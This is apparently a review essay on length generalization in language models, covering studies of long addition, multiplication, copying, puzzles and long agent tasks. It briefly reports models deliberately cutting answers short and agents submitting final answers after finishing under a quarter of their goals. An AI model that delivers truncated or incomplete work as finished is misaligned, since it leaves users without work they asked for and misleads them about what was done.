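People who test GPT-5 or Claude usually can't look up which sums, puzzles and programs the model trained on. A random 80-digit sum is almost certainly new to the model, but if it trained on other 80-digit sums, as it may have, the test doesn't go beyond the lengths it saw in training. Researchers often have to infer the limits of the training data from the point where accuracy drops, even though that drop is what they want to explain.

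Benchmark scores can give indirect signs of what a model has trained on. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models did worse on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 problems. Human contestants did better on the 2025 problems, so the models may have trained on the older ones. Companies also replace their models every few months, and some models generate hidden reasoning or run code before they reply. A reported failure therefore means little without the model's name and date and the test conditions.

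### Multiplication and logic puzzles in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models: GPT-3 (late 2022), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023) and GPT-4 (March 2023). The tasks were multiplying numbers of up to five digits, working out from clues who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two that are next to each other. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on the largest. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 59%.

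To set a known limit on the problem sizes in the training data, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products of small numbers. The model became almost perfect on new products of the same sizes but failed on larger ones, whether or not it wrote out its steps. Training for 60 passes through the data cost $50,000 and did not lead to grokking.

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of a problem to calculations from their training data. Partial calculations from problems a model got right appeared in its training data more often than those from problems it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and problems made of common pieces may be easier for other reasons. Other evidence came from the written steps. When models multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, a size missing from their training examples, 82.3% of their correct answers followed work that contained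 at least one error.

They also offer a proof that errors must pile up. Suppose a model makes a mistake at any step with probability ε, and gets back from a wrong value to the right one with probability at most c. After many steps, its chance of being right is at most about

c / (c + ε)

With ε = 1%, this is zero if the model never recovers from an error (c = 0) and 90% if c = 9%. Dziri and colleagues argue that c is tiny, because a wrong intermediate number leads to the right answer only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that writes each step once and never revisits it, but not for one that checks its work. The proof also uses no facts about transformers, so its assumptions would hold equally well for a person doing arithmetic without checking it.

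### Copying and retrieval after pretraining

The theoretical limits on copying and on the memory cell apply to networks that learn a single task from scratch. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) looked for the same limits in models pretrained on large amounts of text. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters, July 2024) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion parameters, September 2024).

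One group of tasks tested retrieval. In the string "k d m d r", the token after the first "d" is "m", and the token after the last "d" is "r". According to the theory, for strings of any length, transformers can learn to find the neighbour of a token's only or first occurrence, but not the neighbour of its last occurrence. Whether the neighbour is on the left or the right should make no difference. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and the strings were 10 to 50 tokens long.

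The results followed a different pattern. All the models were better at finding the token on the right than the one on the left. They did poorly with first occurrences, which should be learnable according to the theory, and the larger models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly, although the theory doesn't class that task as learnable. Neither result contradicts the theorems. The copying test probably lay within the models' training support, since fifty tokens is very short for models that train on texts of thousands. And a theorem about what a network can learn doesn't determine which skills a prompt with five examples will bring out.

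Veitsman and colleagues suspect that pretraining causes the left–right difference. Predicting the next word often requires continuing a phrase that appeared earlier, but hardly ever requires recalling what came before that phrase, so models may develop many more circuits for continuing phrases. Fine-tuning removed the difference on the tasks that the theory counts as learnable, so the architecture did not cause it on those tasks.

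Longer copies were less reliable. Veitsman and colleagues gave the models paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled mock Latin and analyzed the copies of roughly the right length. Mistakes began mainly after tokens that had been followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, where an induction head cannot determine which one comes next. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, presumably because a sentence's meaning helps determine how it continues. They conclude that pretraining strengthens some abilities without removing the underlying limits. The positions of the errors support this, but don't show how often copying fails or how the failure rate changes with length.

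### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

The most detailed test of how length affects commercial models uses addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, February 2026) reports results on 10,000 sums per model, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Both numbers in a sum were random and had the same length. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer." The lenient grading ignored commas and accepted a reply with several numbers if any of them was correct.

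Every model that worked without code fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer. Most had a noticeable error rate even at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for most wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted sideways. For 4527 + 1238, a shift of one place gives 45270 + 1238 = 46508 instead of 5765. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, which would happen by chance in about 0.002% of cases. In a close carry error, the model gets the carry wrong in a column that only just produces one or only just fails to. In 23 + 46, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 79 instead of 69. In 23 + 47, they add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry writes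 60 instead of 70.

| Model | Released | Digits per token | Share of mistakes that fit either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 1 | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

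Misalignment errors seem to depend on how digits are split into tokens. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The model was clearly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also group digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which use single-digit tokens, most often shifted it by one. The typical shift was therefore one whole token. Models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help as long as no shorter group is left over.

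In these failures, the model does not find the matching digit, a step that position coupling and signpost tokens handle for small networks. The model may still have learned the rules of addition correctly.

### What the carry errors suggest

Errors at close carries appear to be nearly independent. If a model has an error rate of p at each of n close carries, its chance of getting them all right is therefore about (1 − p)ⁿ. Accuracy of 99.9% per step, for example, gives about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps without error, but only 37% for 1,000 steps. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has around 20. A model with 99% accuracy on each would get 82% of such sums right if it made no other mistakes.

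Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p to match each model's overall accuracy, so agreement on accuracy was guaranteed, and the informative test was the position of the first error. If errors are independent, a model should have the same chance of error at each close carry it reaches. The observed positions were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer errors than expected at the last close carry.

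This pattern suggests that the models have learned the rule but apply it unreliably. A model that hadn't learned to carry would miss the carry from a column that sums to 15 as often as from one that sums to 10. The gradual decline also fits errors in applying the rule, and the mistakes were concentrated on the hardest decisions.

The rule may still be only an approximation of the one that children learn. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models anticipate carries by estimating a continuous quantity, the carry potential. For a given digit, it is

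Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. For the first digit of 4999 + 5000, Φ is 0.999 and there is no carry. For 4999 + 5001, it is exactly 1 and there is one. A little noise in the estimate is harmless when Φ is 0.5 but can easily change the answer here.

On this account, the chance of an error depends on how close Φ is to a whole number, so the single probability p in the simpler model is an average over easy and hard carries. This account would also explain why the errors look like noise, since an approximate method can work at any length and still make mistakes when Φ is near a whole number.

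The account doesn't extend neatly to multiplication. In October 2026, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested it in *Close enough?* on five open models with at most a few billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, a flat line predicted its errors better than the best-fitting noise curve did. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Two other Qwen models showed this effect more weakly, and the Llama and Gemma models didn't show it. Different models therefore seem to make mistakes in different ways, even on similar tasks.

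Running code removed nearly all the addition errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python script, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 100 digits. The model made errors only when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

### The dispute over growing puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles. Addition has one fixed procedure, but in a puzzle a model may also have to work out what to do. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river under restrictions on who may be together.

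The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, all from January 2025. They also included Claude without its written reasoning and DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning counterpart of R1. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens, although they were well below their limit. Including the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made hardly any difference.

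Within days came a reply. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Lawsen says Claude Opus largely wrote, made three objections:

- A full list of moves can exceed the permitted length of the output, and models sometimes stop early on purpose, with remarks about not making the answer too long.
- The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, yet the graders counted those cases as failures.
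- When the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one.

The second objection was right, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found that the original tests included impossible puzzles. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs. They point out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and that the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

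The first objection explains only part of the collapse in accuracy. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token output can hold the solution for up to 12 disks. Accuracy collapsed at around 8 disks, where the solution needs about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and attributes it to models ending their answers before reaching the limit. But Shojaee and colleagues report that with 8 disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. Shortening an answer would not explain a wrong move before the point where the answer stops. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the Tower of Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks.

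A constant error rate doesn't fit these results either. If half of all attempts go wrong by move 40, each move is right about 98.3% of the time. At that rate, a model would solve the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in only 58% of attempts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. It also went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable from early on. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the team switched off randomness in choosing tokens, so that randomness wasn't the cause.

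Whether the third objection holds depends on what the test is meant to measure. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that the standard program is probably in the training data, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. They therefore don't allow tools in their test. Both points are fair, but the program is a correct rule for any number of disks, wherever the model got it. A model that writes the program but fails to make 255 moves can express the right rule as code but can't reliably carry it out itself.

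The river puzzle may be different. Its solution takes only eleven moves, too few for small errors to add up, and Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web. If so, the difficulty comes from a lack of training examples rather than the length of the solution.

### How many steps a model can carry out

Sinha and colleagues' running-total task requires no planning. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, managed 432. If each model has a 50% chance of success at that length and errors are independent, their accuracy per step would be about 99.97% and 99.84%. Short problems would hardly show this difference. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, failed within four steps in a single turn, while its counterpart R1, which reasons first, completed more than 100.

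Models lose accuracy partly because of mistakes in their earlier work and partly because the record of that work grows. Even when the researchers replaced every earlier answer with a correct one, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to remove the influence of this record in the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. At each step, the model receives only the current position and writes one move and the resulting position.

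Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach to 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model produced a single move. The system discarded replies with warning signs such as a wrong format, then kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

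pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model with 99% accuracy per move has almost no chance of finishing. The formula gives a 34% chance of a perfect run with k = 3 and about 99% with k = 4. The actual system made every move correctly, using relatively small models that didn't reason before answering.

This is strong evidence that the collapse at 8 disks doesn't reflect a limit on single moves. The result isn't length generalization by the model, though, because the model solves a million short problems while an ordinary program runs the loop and stores the position, and people decided in advance what counts as one step. Voting can't remove a mistake that a model makes every time, so Meyerson and colleagues' success also suggests that the models' errors on this task were mostly random.

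### Claims of a fixed horizon

In June 2026, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argued that unaided reasoning has a much nearer limit. Their main task gives a model a row of items and a target order, and asks for a series of swaps of neighbours that leads from one to the other. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. Across twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. The table shows five of them, with accuracy on problems deeper than 20:

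| Model | Released | Unaided | With an exact solver | Depth at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | September 2024 | 17.2% | 76.1% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 18.4% | 78.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |

The other seven were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all from 2024, and o3-mini, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

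For GPT-4o, the results fit an error rate that rises with each step, from about 2% at the start to 5% at step 30. This gives a success rate of 78% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, compared with 55% at depth 30 if the error rate stayed at 2%. Guo and colleagues think that attention spreads over more tokens as the reasoning gets longer, so the model loses track of the current order. In five open models, more diffuse attention was correlated with lower accuracy, but both change with depth, so one may not cause the other.

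Guo and colleagues call the limit architectural, mainly because fine-tuning on ideal solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. That test used one 8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples, so it is weak evidence about transformers in general. GPT-5 reached 2,100 steps in the running-total test, so the horizon of 19 to 31 steps does not apply to every task. The swap puzzle requires the model to find a route as well as follow it, and the solver does both, so the gain from using it can't be attributed to better tracking alone. Guo and colleagues say that an exact solver gives an upper bound on what a tool could contribute, and that their figures for reasoning models, which ran at medium effort, are lower bounds. Even with the solver, models failed in 6–24% of cases because they made mistakes passing information to and from it.

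Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, make a similar claim on weaker evidence. They asked seven models to add up products such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + …. All were perfect with 12 products and failed somewhere between 20 and 30. These were older or smaller models: GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek V3 from 2024, and Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 235B from 2025. The paper attributes the failure to a fixed limit on how many results attention can hold at once. But a running total is enough to do this sum, without holding all the results at once.

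Another of their tests shows that a problem's length can be hard to define. The models had to sum as many as 300 copies of the same number. Claude 3.5 Haiku got every sum right by turning it into a single multiplication, so it needed no more steps for 300 terms than for five.

### Models of late 2026

All these results come from models that are older or much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, the leading public models of December 2026. Newer models may stay accurate at much greater lengths than the ones reported here.

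GPT-5 made mistakes in adding two long numbers. Bolton and colleagues mention that a year later, OpenAI's models had produced a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof suggests that this line of models can follow a rule through many steps, despite the errors in addition.

A short-answer test measures how reliable a model is when it gets one attempt, shows no working and has nothing to check the result against. In the terms of Dziri and colleagues' formula, it estimates the error rate ε when the chance of recovery c is close to zero. When a model searches for a proof, by contrast, a failed attempt loses only time, and the model or a proof checker can catch a wrong step. A model can therefore score low on 80-digit sums and still do excellent mathematics. The low score still matters wherever people rely on a number that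 a model has given without working it out or running code. A reasoning model told to write only the answer may still work privately first, so the test may not measure the same thing in every model.

Newer models have been tested as agents, which carry out long jobs with tools. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2026 (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) simulated business tasks of increasing size. As the workload grew from about 64,000 to a million tokens, the average share of completed goals fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. At the largest size, Grok 4.6 completed 73.4% of the goals and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 21.3%. Many agents stopped too early. In 54% of the failed final answers at that size, the agent had completed less than a quarter of the goals and used less than half of its permitted tool calls.

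Length alone can't explain such a decline, since the larger tasks also had more goals that depended on one another and more shared resources to manage. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 technical tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of 15 models and a direct predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 37 of them (48.1%), nearly all within the first hour. Half of the 24 tasks that no model solved involved finding and repairing faults in an existing analysis, which can be difficult even when the repair takes few steps.
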